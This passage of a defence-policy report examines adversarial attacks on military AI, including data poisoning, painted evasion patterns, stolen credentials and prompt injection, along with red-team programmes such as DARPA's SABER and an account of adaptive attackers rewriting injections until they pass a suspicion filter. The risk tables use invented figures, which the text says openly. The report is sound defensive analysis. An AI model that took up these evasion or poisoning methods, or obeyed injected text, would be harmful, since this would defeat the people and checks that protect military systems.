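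Each chance assumes that the previous event has happened. "Unnoticed" means nobody notices in time to protect the flights. The consequence is the number of flights exposed to a hidden launcher. The figures below are invented and cover a six-month deployment.

| Route | Attempt | Success | Unnoticed | Flights exposed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted pattern | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.08 |
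| Poisoned retraining data | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 15 | 0.24 |
| Stolen credentials | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 2.40 |

The total is 2.72 exposed flights, and stolen credentials account for almost nine-tenths of it. On these numbers, the unit should secure its logins before it pays for a more robust model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, similarly calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against "many (probably most)" adversarial attacks. The numbers in this example are invented, so they are not evidence for that advice.

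The formula is more useful for finding out which guesses matter. Suppose the intelligence staff have no idea whether the opponent will try to poison the retraining data. For that route to match stolen credentials, the chance of an attempt would have to be

2.40 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 × 15) = 1

Even if a poisoning attempt were certain, poisoning would pose only as much risk as an attack through the unit's logins. The unit can therefore start by securing its logins, without waiting for better intelligence about poisoning.

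### How the formula can mislead

Suppose the unit gives its administrators physical security keys, and the chance of success with stolen credentials drops from 0.3 to 0.03. The risk from that route falls to 0.24, and the total risk appears to fall by 79%, to 0.56. The real reduction may be smaller, because an intelligent opponent changes its plans in response.

Before the change, an attempt with stolen credentials would have exposed 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 flights on average, against 2.4 for an attempt at poisoning. Afterwards it would expose only 0.3, which makes poisoning the better choice for the opponent. If the chance of a poisoning attempt now rises to 0.8 and the chance of an attempt with stolen credentials falls to 0.1, the new total is

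0.08 + (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 15) + (0.1 × 0.03 × 0.5 × 20) = 2.03

The real improvement is about a quarter. The keys were still worth buying, but the unit has to recalculate after each new defence and assume that the opponent will do the same. The formula also leaves out the resources the opponent needs for each attack, which Zhang and colleagues include in their advice on threat assessment. Disguising launchers for weeks takes crews and vehicles away from other work, so a hard-pressed opponent might not switch to it.

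Most of the inputs are also poorly known. For the poisoning route, an assessor might put the chance of an attempt between 0.02 and 0.3, of success between 0.05 and 0.5, and of going unnoticed between 0.5 and 0.95. The risk could then be from 0.0075 to 2.14 exposed flights, a 285-fold range. A briefing that shows only the figure of 0.24 would overstate how precisely the risk is known. Testers could narrow the range by poisoning a copy of the classifier, but no test will reveal the opponent's intentions.

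An average doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. The 2.40 for stolen credentials comes from a 12% chance (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5) of exposing 20 flights and an 88% chance of exposing none. A commander may worry far more about that risk than about a near-certain loss of two or three flights, even though the averages are similar.

Repeated attempts also raise the odds that at least one succeeds. If a pattern has a 10% chance of hiding each launcher, and the chances are independent, an opponent who paints ten launchers has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of hiding at least one. If the launchers were identical and carried the same pattern, the chances would not be independent, and all ten might be hidden or detected together.

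Finally, separate rows leave out attacks that combine routes. An intruder with a stolen password could put mislabelled images straight into the store of retraining footage. The intruder would then avoid the main difficulty with poisoning, which is getting the integrator to select the right footage. The unit would need a fourth row for this combined attack.

### What the published methods add

Published methods help mainly with listing the ways in and the opponent's possible aims. They offer less help with the probabilities.

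The NCSC's 2026 paper on adversarial machine learning is meant to provide a common language for threat modelling. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, it defines seven classes of attack: probing a model to learn its characteristics, inferring its training data, poisoning that data, training a model maliciously, manipulating inputs, tampering with model files, and attacking the hardware a model runs on. A table links each class to one or more of eight goals, such as reconnaissance, wasting resources, evading detection and gaining wider access to the system.

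An assessor can start from an opponent's goal, such as evading detection, and use the table to find the classes of attack to look for. The assessor can also start from a weakness, such as unchecked retraining data, and see what an opponent could gain from it. The table also includes routes that a unit might forget, such as the hardware on which the model runs, although according to the paper, hardware attacks need more research.

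The paper covers only attacks that exploit features specific to machine learning. The painted pattern is model input manipulation and the disguised launchers are training data poisoning, but an intruder who uses a stolen password to change a threshold doesn't fit any of the seven classes well. A unit that used the list alone could overlook this intrusion, the highest risk in the example. The NCSC says that ordinary security controls remain the foundation, and that specialised defences against machine-learning attacks are often immature and not widely deployed, so an assessor should be cautious about how much risk those defences will remove.

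MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are what they want to achieve at each stage, and techniques, which are how they do it. Its value for an assessment is that it breaks an attack into stages. An opponent with a painted pattern might have to

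1. discover what family of model the unit uses,
2. train a substitute model,
3. check that the pattern works on the substitute,
4. get the painted launcher in front of the drone's camera, and
5. evade the real classifier.

If the opponent had a 63% chance of succeeding at each stage, the chance of completing all five would be 0.63⁵, or about 10%, the invented figure in the table. Estimating each stage separately is easier than guessing the total. It also shows where the unit could disrupt the attack, for example by not publishing the name of its model.

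ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on demonstrations by AI red teams, groups authorised to attack a system as an opponent would. According to NCSC's principles, it also covers what academic research suggests is possible. An entry therefore shows that a technique exists, but not that any opponent uses it against armed forces, and the number of entries doesn't indicate how likely an attack is.

The Pentagon's Tailoring Guide relies heavily on ATLAS. It sorts threats by stage of a system's life and matches each stage with security controls from the government's standard catalogue. It also marks whether each control applies to the model, the computers that run it, or both. This helps a security officer who knows the catalogue but not machine learning. The guide also lists the people who should take part in developing a model securely, including data scientists, privacy officers, lawyers and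 end users.

For deployed systems, the guide lists 23 threats, including evasion, model extraction, a flood of meaningless data and "injection attacks". Its countermeasures for all 23 are in one general paragraph, which covers configuration, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Only contingency planning and monitoring would help much against a painted launcher. The guide describes its tables as a starting point and lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so two commands could lawfully reach opposite decisions about the same classifier. The guide does not apply retroactively, though owners of systems already in operation should use it for upgrades and annual reviews.

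David McKeown, DoD's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that an earlier set of AI controls was "a little bit more vague" than usual but a start. DoD's voluntary *Defense AI Guide on Risk* offers a way to quantify an AI system's overall risk, which covers much more than hostile attacks.

Hub France IA comes closer to the formula. It rates each attack for its impact on availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability, and for its technical ease, based on the time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access the attacker needs. Specialists can judge these five things more easily than a probability of success, and can see where they disagree. But the likelihood of an attack also depends on whether an opponent has a reason to carry it out, which is for the intelligence staff to judge.

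### The dispute over likelihood

Researchers disagree about how much these attacks threaten armed forces. In 2019, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center named the military as one of the five areas most immediately affected and warned that critical parts of society were already vulnerable. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies.

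Their first reason is that these attacks are hard to deliver. An opponent outside the network has to change something in the physical world, and in their Jeep trials a printed pattern quickly stopped working as distance increased. They estimate that a pattern might have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch, which rules out moving vehicles. The printed decal trials of 2026 found no sign that patterns transferred from simulation to reality, which broadly supports their view. However, patterns that cover a whole car have worked much better at street level.

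They also argue that simpler methods often work better. Speaker-identification software recognised the speaker in 82% of clips of Mandarin speech. Carefully computed noise reduced this to 70%, but ordinary static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which a listener wouldn't notice, made the software much less accurate.

This comparison is less fair than it looks. The researchers had designed the computed noise to fool speech-to-text software, so its weak effect on speaker identification is not surprising. Their second objection is that the noise stopped working when they played it into a microphone and transmitted it by radio. They also acknowledge newer attacks that work over the air without knowledge of the model, though mostly in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone.

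In simulated radar images, metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detection model's score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the model on such images brought the score back to 56%. The researchers conclude that reflectors are a poor tactic, especially because they show up as bright spots that attract attention. But the model recovers only if someone notices the reflectors and retrains it, and an opponent may need the attack to work for only one day.

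The study has limits, most of which its authors state. It covers hiding objects but not using decoys to overwhelm analysts. It also omits attacks delivered through a computer network, on the grounds that an intruder could do more destructive things there. That is a good reason to rank network security first but a weaker reason to ignore quiet manipulation, because an intruder who wants helicopters to keep flying into danger would not want to break the system.

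RAND published the study in December 2022, before armed forces gave language models to large numbers of staff. According to The Record, by August 2023 the NCSC was warning that prompt injection appeared to be a fundamental flaw in these models. Most of the reasons for doubt apply poorly to language models.

Distance and lighting don't affect a hidden instruction in a document, and staff bring the document into the network themselves. The attacker needs no printer or trial flights and may need little knowledge of the model, since the same wording has worked on several models in public tests. There is also no obvious simpler alternative, because few attacks take less effort than writing a sentence. Zhang and colleagues could also assume that developers would easily update a model against a specific attack once they had found it. Developers can do this for one wording of a prompt injection,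 but the attacker can write another in minutes.

In the RAND scenario, people also reviewed every detection before anyone acted on it, whereas an agent with wide permissions may act before anyone has reviewed its decision.

AI has also made ordinary intrusion cheaper. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers exploited known flaws with common tools, but AI agents let them work faster and more persistently at low cost. This gives the helicopter unit reason to raise the estimate for attempts to steal credentials, but it has no direct bearing on the painted pattern.

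RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, seems at first to contradict the institute's earlier work. It finds that adversarial attacks may tip the balance between offence and defence towards the attacker and that wider access to the technology could empower non-state groups. It also examines how such attacks might affect escalation between states.

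The earlier study tested whether particular attacks work, while RAND's 2026 findings come from five scenarios of what could follow if attacks succeeded. An assessor can use the scenarios to think about consequences and fallbacks, and the Jeep trials to judge painted patterns seen from high above. Neither study gives a success rate for a hidden instruction aimed at a particular military AI assistant with particular permissions. The unit would have to attack its own system to measure that rate.

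## Testing AI systems the way an opponent would attack them

A unit that wants to know how often an attack works on its own system has to carry out the attack or have someone else do it. AI red teams do this job. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) repeats the NIST definition, under which a red team is meant to show the defenders what damage a successful attack does and which of their defences work.

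### How it differs from an accuracy test and a cyber test

To test the accuracy of the helicopter unit's classifier, testers would run it on several thousand labelled photographs and count the errors. In a cyber test, they would try to break into the computers that run it. The classifier could pass both tests and still miss a painted launcher, because neither involves showing one to the drone.

| | Accuracy test | Cyber test | AI red-team test |
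|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model | Networks, computers and accounts | The model, its sensors and data, its surroundings and the people who use its output |
| Access | Testers have the model and labelled data | Agreed beforehand, sometimes none | Agreed beforehand, from full knowledge to none |
| Rules | A fixed set of test data | Which machines testers may attack, and when they must stop | The same, plus which objects they may alter, which signals they may disrupt and whether their data may reach retraining |
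| Measure | Share of correct answers | Access gained, data taken, services stopped | Effect on the mission, such as flights sent past a hidden launcher |
| Report | Error rates | Weaknesses and repairs | Weaknesses and repairs, with the time, cost and knowledge each attack needed |
| Retest | When the model changes | After repairs | After repairs, retraining or a supplier's update, with new attacks as well as old ones |

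The Pentagon has a well-established six-phase procedure for cyber tests, which begins with working out the security requirements and ends with testers acting as the opponent. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) compared this with the department's work on AI security, which had not gone beyond isolated searches for weaknesses. He also found that the department lacked a testing ground, adequate tools and proper certification guidelines for AI red teams.

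### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA opened the SABER programme, managed by Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, to bidders in March 2025 to fill these gaps. The programme's premise, as stated in DARPA's *SABER*, is that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The security risks of battlefield AI therefore remain largely unknown.

DARPA's solicitation for the programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats the success rates of laboratory attacks as an upper limit, because most researchers give the attacker the model's weights and direct control of its input without considering how an opponent would get either. DARPA wants to know how close a real attack could come to that limit.

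The premise is narrower than it sounds, because RAND had already filmed its patterned Jeep from a drone and a British team had attacked the AI of an experimental naval vessel by 2023. But RAND's attacker had complete knowledge of the models, and neither project required its attackers to break into a working military system.

SABER combines four kinds of technique, which DARPA abbreviates to PACE:

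- **physical**, such as a printed pattern or a decoy
- **adversarial AI**, meaning inputs calculated to make a model err
- **cyber**, such as breaking into a database of training images
- **electronic warfare**, which uses emitted energy to disrupt sensors

A red team might steal a model's weights through the network, use them to design a pattern for a vehicle, and then dazzle the thermal camera as the vehicle passes. Together, these steps might hide the vehicle from a system that checks two sensors against each other, though no single step would. DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill chain. Bastian says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

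In SABER, an attack counts only if it works through the AI. The red team may steal model weights to design a better adversarial pattern, or tamper with sensor data so that the AI steers a vehicle the wrong way, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the team from spending time proving that a hacker can halt a vehicle, which is already well known. A real opponent would ignore the rule, so a system that does well in SABER still needs an ordinary cyber test.

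Under the solicitation, the red team starts without passwords, model weights or planted backdoors. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), published later that month, adds that the exercises will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box attacks. The comparison could be one of the programme's most useful results, because RAND found that keeping a small classifier secret protected it very little, and SABER could show whether the same holds for a vehicle with several sensors.

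Two omissions limit what the armed forces can learn from SABER. It assesses weaknesses but does not develop defences, although the red team will share its findings with the systems' owners. It also excludes generative AI, including the staff assistants and cyber agents that are vulnerable to prompt injection. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models but paid little attention to older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. That is a fair reason to divide the work, but a company's tests of its own chatbot do not cover an assistant that a military integrator has connected to a unit's files.

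### The vehicle, the drone and the score

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with these combined techniques and tools can assess battlefield AI more effectively than one without them. Companies develop the attack tools, other teams lend the AI systems to be tested, and a government team carries out the attacks and measures the results.

The first exercise uses a driverless ground vehicle that crosses rough terrain to reach a goal. It will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and a laser sensor. The red team tries to reduce its average speed. The second exercise uses a rotary-wing drone with an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one. The red team tries to make it fail reconnaissance or strike missions. The exercises include a working system for retraining the models. The red team may try to poison the training data, but DARPA does not promise that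 the owners will train on that data.

Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments of at least seven days in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which gives a baseline, and the new tools in the later ones. This is a weak test of the hypothesis, because by month 9 the team will also have had eight months to get to know the vehicle. A second team with the same experience but only the existing tools would separate the two effects, but the published plan doesn't include one.

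Bastian's slides give a formula for the red team's effectiveness, *R*. The first step is to divide the system's performance under attack by its normal performance, which gives *P*. Then

*R* = 1 ÷ (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

where *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each put on a common scale, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that add up to 1. A lower *P*, *T* or *C* raises *R*. The plan calls for *R* to rise above the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

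Suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and an attack slows it to 12, so that *P* = 0.6. Let *a* be 0.5 and the other two weights 0.25 each, with *T* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.4. Then

*R* = 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.125 + 0.1) ≈ 1.90

If the team learns to prepare the same attack faster and more cheaply, so that *T* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.1, then

*R* = 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.05 + 0.025) ≈ 2.67

The team has reached the 40% target, yet the vehicle is no slower than before. The result is still useful because an opponent can repeat a cheap attack more often. But a commander deciding whether to send the vehicle down a road needs to see *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

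### Contracts, and results so far

BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 to develop techniques and tools for the assessments, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It is developing physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

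The programme lasts 24 months, with four months of planning, the two nine-month exercises and a short final stage for writing up the methods. If it began with BAE's contract, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, followed by the drone exercise until November 2027. Kitware's announcement came later, so the actual dates may be later too.

No results were public by late October 2026. The full results may never be, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish. DARPA chose systems that could enter service within one to three years, so units may receive some of them before the red team has finished.

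### A British checklist tested at sea

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, took a more modest approach. Their framework, RED-AI, is a checklist with five stages:

1. Agree the scope, access, rules and disclosure of findings with the system's owner.
2. Gather public and internal information and build a threat model.
3. Attack the system, then rank the threats by ease, gain to the attacker and effect.
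4. Report the weaknesses, the suggested repairs and anything the testers could not examine thoroughly.
5. Retest after the repairs, and again periodically as new attacks appear.

Testers tried this approach on Bauza, an uncrewed vessel that the University of Plymouth operates with the Royal Navy. Bauza carries sensors that support anti-submarine warfare. A remote operator controls it by satellite, and if the link fails, the vessel must either drift or continue without an operator. Testers therefore need to know what an attack would do while the link is down and nobody on shore can correct the AI.

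Attacking the collision software of a full-size vessel at sea could wreck the vessel, so the team put a mock-up of the software on a second boat, Yellow Tin, and attacked that instead. The test still included real waves, reflections and changing light, at much lower risk, but some results depend on how closely the mock-up matched the original.

Walter and colleagues report many weaknesses, from poisoning to adversarial patches. They withheld the full report, partly for confidentiality, and left the retest out of the paper, so readers can't tell whether any repair worked. That matters because repair and retest are the main things RED-AI offers that SABER does not. RED-AI has no equivalent of SABER's score, but an owner could use the RED-AI checklist now and measure speed lost or missions failed, as SABER does.

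### What a clean result proves

One successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a test in which every attack fails is much weaker evidence that the system has none.

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, independently of the other attempts. The chance that it fails in all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with such a result, testers set this chance to 5%:

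(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, which gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an attack never succeeds in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its success rate at about 3/n. With no successes in 300 trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the attack works less than about 1% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials with no successes. The 2.3% figure for Anthropic's browser test came from applying the same rule to 129 scenarios.

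Field tests rarely include enough trials to establish a low failure rate. If a drone flies four missions a day for seven days and the red team never makes it fail, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 28, or about 11%. A commander who plans to fly 100 missions under the same attack could not rule out ten failures.

The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one pass over a vehicle are closer to one trial than to 300. A similar problem arises when testers fly past ten different patterns 30 times each and the drone finds every vehicle. They have 300 trials of those ten patterns on average, but only ten trials of the method that produced them. The bound on whether an eleventh pattern from the same method would work is about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small *n*.)

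The most serious limit is that the bound covers only the attacks that testers tried, and more trials can't fix that. If a red team tests printed patterns 3,000 times and never tries poisoning, the upper bound on poisoning's success rate is still 100%. Testers can't sample at random from an opponent's future ideas, as they can from the scenes a system will probably meet when they test accuracy, and the opponent will look for the attack they missed. A useful report therefore lists what the red team tried, under what conditions and with how much access, before it gives any rate.

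### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Even a long list of attacks goes out of date once an opponent studies the defence. Suppose an integrator protects an assistant with a filter that gives every incoming document a suspicion score *g* and rejects it if the score reaches a limit *k*. Testers replay a thousand old injections and the filter stops them all. By the rule of three, the success rate is below 0.3%. An adaptive attacker looks instead for a text *a* that meets two conditions:

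the model obeys *a*, and *g*(*a*) < *k*

The attacker tries a text, sees whether the filter or the model stopped it, rewrites it and tries again. The people who wrote the old injections could not do this because they had never seen the filter.

In October 2025, Nasr and others tested published defences for language models against attackers who adapted in this way. The attackers defeated most of them, including some whose designers had reported very low attack success rates. Testing against fixed sets of known attacks had made the defences look far stronger than they were.

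These were research defences, and the attackers had more freedom to experiment than an outsider would normally have against a closed military network. An opponent with stolen weights or a copy of an openly published model would have that freedom too. A buyer told that a defence "blocked 99% of attacks" should therefore ask whether the attackers knew how it worked, how long they had and whether they could revise their attempts. A result such as "a skilled team that knew the design failed for 200 hours" would be more informative.

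SABER allows some adaptation, since the red team can learn from one experiment before the next. The red team can't consult the system's owners during the exercise. Defence is also outside SABER's scope, so the programme may not show what happens when the owners adapt too.

### Monitoring after approval

A test result applies to the version that the testers attacked. The integrator retrains the helicopter unit's classifier every month, so a test in March may be a poor guide to the version in use by June. A supplier that hosts a language model can replace it, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust its filters overnight, and users may see no difference on their screens. The contract determines whether the supplier has to announce the change. The unit should at least record which version produced each output, or it won't be able to connect a new kind of error with an update.

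A red team can't attack every version from scratch, since twelve seven-day tests a year would take 84 days for one classifier alone. It takes less time to save every attack that has worked, run them all automatically on each new version, and do a full red-team test only after a major change. The automatic run finds old weaknesses that have returned but, for the reasons given above, won't find new ones.

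Performance can also drift while the model stays the same, for instance when crews start flying the drone higher. Testers can detect this only by checking outputs where the system is used. DARPA describes how an attacker could cause a similar problem deliberately, by breaking into the training data store and poisoning the data so that the model performs badly in one environment but still does well on test ranges. Repeating the range test would not reveal the poisoning.

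Monitoring by hand is slow to detect moderate changes. Suppose the classifier normally gets 5% of vehicles wrong, and analysts check 50 vehicles a week and raise an alarm if they find five or more errors. At the normal error rate, they would raise a false alarm in about 10% of weeks. If the error rate doubled to 10%, they would raise the alarm in only about 57% of weeks. An attack that hides just one type of launcher might not change the overall error rate, so analysts should also check the most dangerous types separately. They can occasionally drive a vehicle with a known pattern past the drone to see whether the software still finds it.

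### GAO's review of ten projects

The best public evidence on how the Pentagon handles such testing comes from GAO's October 2026 review. GAO surveyed officials from ten defence organisations between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The projects included automatic target recognition.

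Six of the ten officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor its outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's six tenets of responsible AI, one of which encourages real-time monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions. She added that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the gaps.

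The more reassuring answers are also ambiguous. An office that has identified no risks may have a safe system, or it may not have looked for any. Continuous monitoring of outputs could mean that an analyst checks for hidden vehicles, or that a dashboard shows whether the server is running. The survey was about responsible AI in general, and a "yes" on monitoring does not show that anyone had tested the system by attacking it.

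The staffing figures come from the department's own records, not the survey. The division that supports responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganisation. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. A council that brings the organisations together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that officials from four organisations told GAO they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October.

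The ten projects are a very small sample of the department's 378, and officials thought the true total was higher. GAO did not choose them at random, and it warns against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. Most of the answers also date from before January 2026, when the Pentagon adopted a strategy that puts more weight on speed.

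### The case for fielding quickly

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth explained the reasoning behind that strategy in a January 2026 speech. He said the department's staffing and committee cycles took months and years, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. Navy officials also describe inaction as a risk.

There is a good argument for this. A unit without a new tool keeps doing the job the old way, with tired analysts who also miss launchers. Delay can keep an older, weaker model in service. Troops who use a system in the field will also find faults that don't appear on a test range.

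An invented calculation for the helicopter unit shows when the argument holds. Without the classifier, four flights a month pass a launcher that nobody saw. With it, the number falls to one, so each month of delay costs three flights. A month-long red-team test has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that the integrator can fix and that would otherwise have exposed 20 flights. On average, the test prevents

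0.2 × 20 = 4 exposed flights

The test is worth a delay of one month but not two. If the chance of finding such a flaw were 10%, it would not justify even one month. People who want to field quickly and people who want to test longer may disagree only because they assume different figures, and there are few published tests on military systems to check those figures against.

The risk of fixing flaws after release depends on the harm they could do. A poor summary of a maintenance log wastes an afternoon, but a drone that picks its own targets can kill civilians, which no software update can undo. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be considered the same thing, since troops learn from testing where a system stops working. In its 2022 plan, the Pentagon similarly claimed that trustworthy systems speed up adoption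 because people are less hesitant to use them. In September 2026, three Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon that they worried it had put adoption and experiments ahead of governance.

The unit can avoid part of this conflict by fielding the classifier in a limited role while the red team works. Analysts would keep watching all the footage, and the software would only point out vehicles they had missed. A hidden launcher would then be no more dangerous than it was without the software, and the unit would collect real footage for the next test. But the classifier would not save analysts any time until the red team had finished, so a short-staffed unit may be tempted to skip this arrangement.

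## Dividing duties between the armed forces and the developer

The helicopter unit may know that the opponent has started painting its launchers, but only the company that trained the classifier can change it, and that company may never hear about the paint. For the division of duties to work, each job should go to whoever can do it, and each party should be required to tell the others what they need to know.

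The developer controls the training data, weights and updates, the integrator controls connections and permissions, and the force knows the mission, the opponent and the classified incidents. The table shows a proposed division of duties on that basis. The last column lists jobs that tend to go unassigned.

| Layer | Developer | Integrator | Armed force | Gap: a job that nobody clearly has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
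| Training data | Record its origin and search it for poisoning | Do the same for fine-tuning data | Vouch for the data and labels it supplies | Establish that a ready-made model has no backdoor |
| Weights | Protect them, harden the model, report any theft | Protect the copy it installs | Protect the copy on its own networks | Warn every force whose model descends from a stolen one |
| Updates | Announce and describe each change | Rerun saved attacks before installing it | Accept or refuse it, and keep the old version | Pay for a new red-team test |
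| Connections and permissions | State which uses it has tested | Grant the minimum and log every action | Decide which actions need a person's approval | Review permissions that several offices added one at a time |
| Sensors and surroundings | Disclose known weaknesses | Keep the raw data beside the output | Watch for new patterns, decoys and jamming | Turn an intelligence report about odd paint into a test of the model |
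| Incidents | Find the cause and repair the model | Preserve the logs and the exact version | Report what happened and how it affected the mission | Tell a developer without clearance about a secret attack |

Telling a developer about a secret attack is difficult because the evidence can also reveal the force's own capabilities. A drone image of a launcher painted with an adversarial pattern, for example, shows how sharp the drone's camera is. The force could pay for a few of the developer's engineers to hold security clearances, or it could copy the pattern onto a scrap lorry, film it with an ordinary camera and send that footage instead. Either method works only if someone is assigned and funded to do it.

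A warning about stolen weights may have to pass through other companies before it reaches the armed forces that use the model. A developer may sell a model to an integrator, which fine-tunes it and sells the result to three armed forces. If a thief copies the original weights, the developer might not know that those forces use a model built on them. The warning reaches them only if every contract in the chain requires the seller to pass it on.

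### What US law already requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy law, attracts a lot of AI legislation because it is one of the few bills that Congress treats as essential every year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Three of its sections directly concern adversarial attacks, and all three place duties on the Pentagon.

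| Section and duty | Deadline | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1512: a department-wide policy on AI security | 16 June 2026 | Not publicly confirmed |
| 1512: a report to Congress on current practice and gaps | 31 August 2026 | Not publicly confirmed |
| 1513: a security framework that contractors must follow | None | Not publicly confirmed |
| 1513: a progress update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | Not publicly confirmed |
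| 1515: AI content in mandatory cybersecurity training | 18 December 2026 | Not yet due |

The report and the update go to congressional committees, and the law doesn't require the Pentagon to publish them. The lack of public confirmation is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadlines.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a policy that sets standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The policy must also address threats including prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks, tampering, supply-chain attacks and model serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when a user loads the model. The list omits evasion. The Pentagon can add painted patterns because the list isn't exhaustive, but an office that worked only from the named threats would prepare for attacks on chatbots and software and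 overlook the launcher.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) will eventually impose security requirements on developers. It requires a framework covering insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. The Pentagon must then amend its procurement rules so that companies have to follow the framework. The framework applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the Pentagon, and it covers model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate the model. For the most capable systems, the top level of protection must resemble that of the government's national security systems.

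Developers have nothing to comply with under section 1513 until the Pentagon changes those procurement rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that the framework has no deadline and that the law ties it to an existing scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which took years to finalise. The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026 to review the burden on companies, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

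The definition of a covered company may also leave a gap. It describes a company that has its own agreement with the department. A developer that sells only to an integrator doesn't clearly fit, unless the new rules require integrators to impose the same terms on their suppliers.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the training to cover "the unique cybersecurity challenges posed by the use of artificial intelligence". It sets no standard for how thorough that coverage must be, so the requirement could mean a serious exercise with a poisoned document or one extra slide in an annual course.

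The FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act also bans AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It orders the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by states. By June 2027, a new team must produce a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

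Congress and the Pentagon may well agree on AI security. Lawfare notes that Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI includes using it securely, so the security sections may fare better than those on ethics. But section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, so a department that puts speed first could lawfully settle for modest rules.

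### The Pentagon's instruction on AI-written software

MeriTalk reports that a detailed instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026, after the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved it on 31 August. It covers software that programmers write with the help of AI, but doesn't set rules for how a company trains a model that recognises tanks.

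The instruction leaves the programming team fully accountable for the security and function of its code, even if an AI model wrote it. The team must treat AI-written code as unverified and test it as rigorously as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety.

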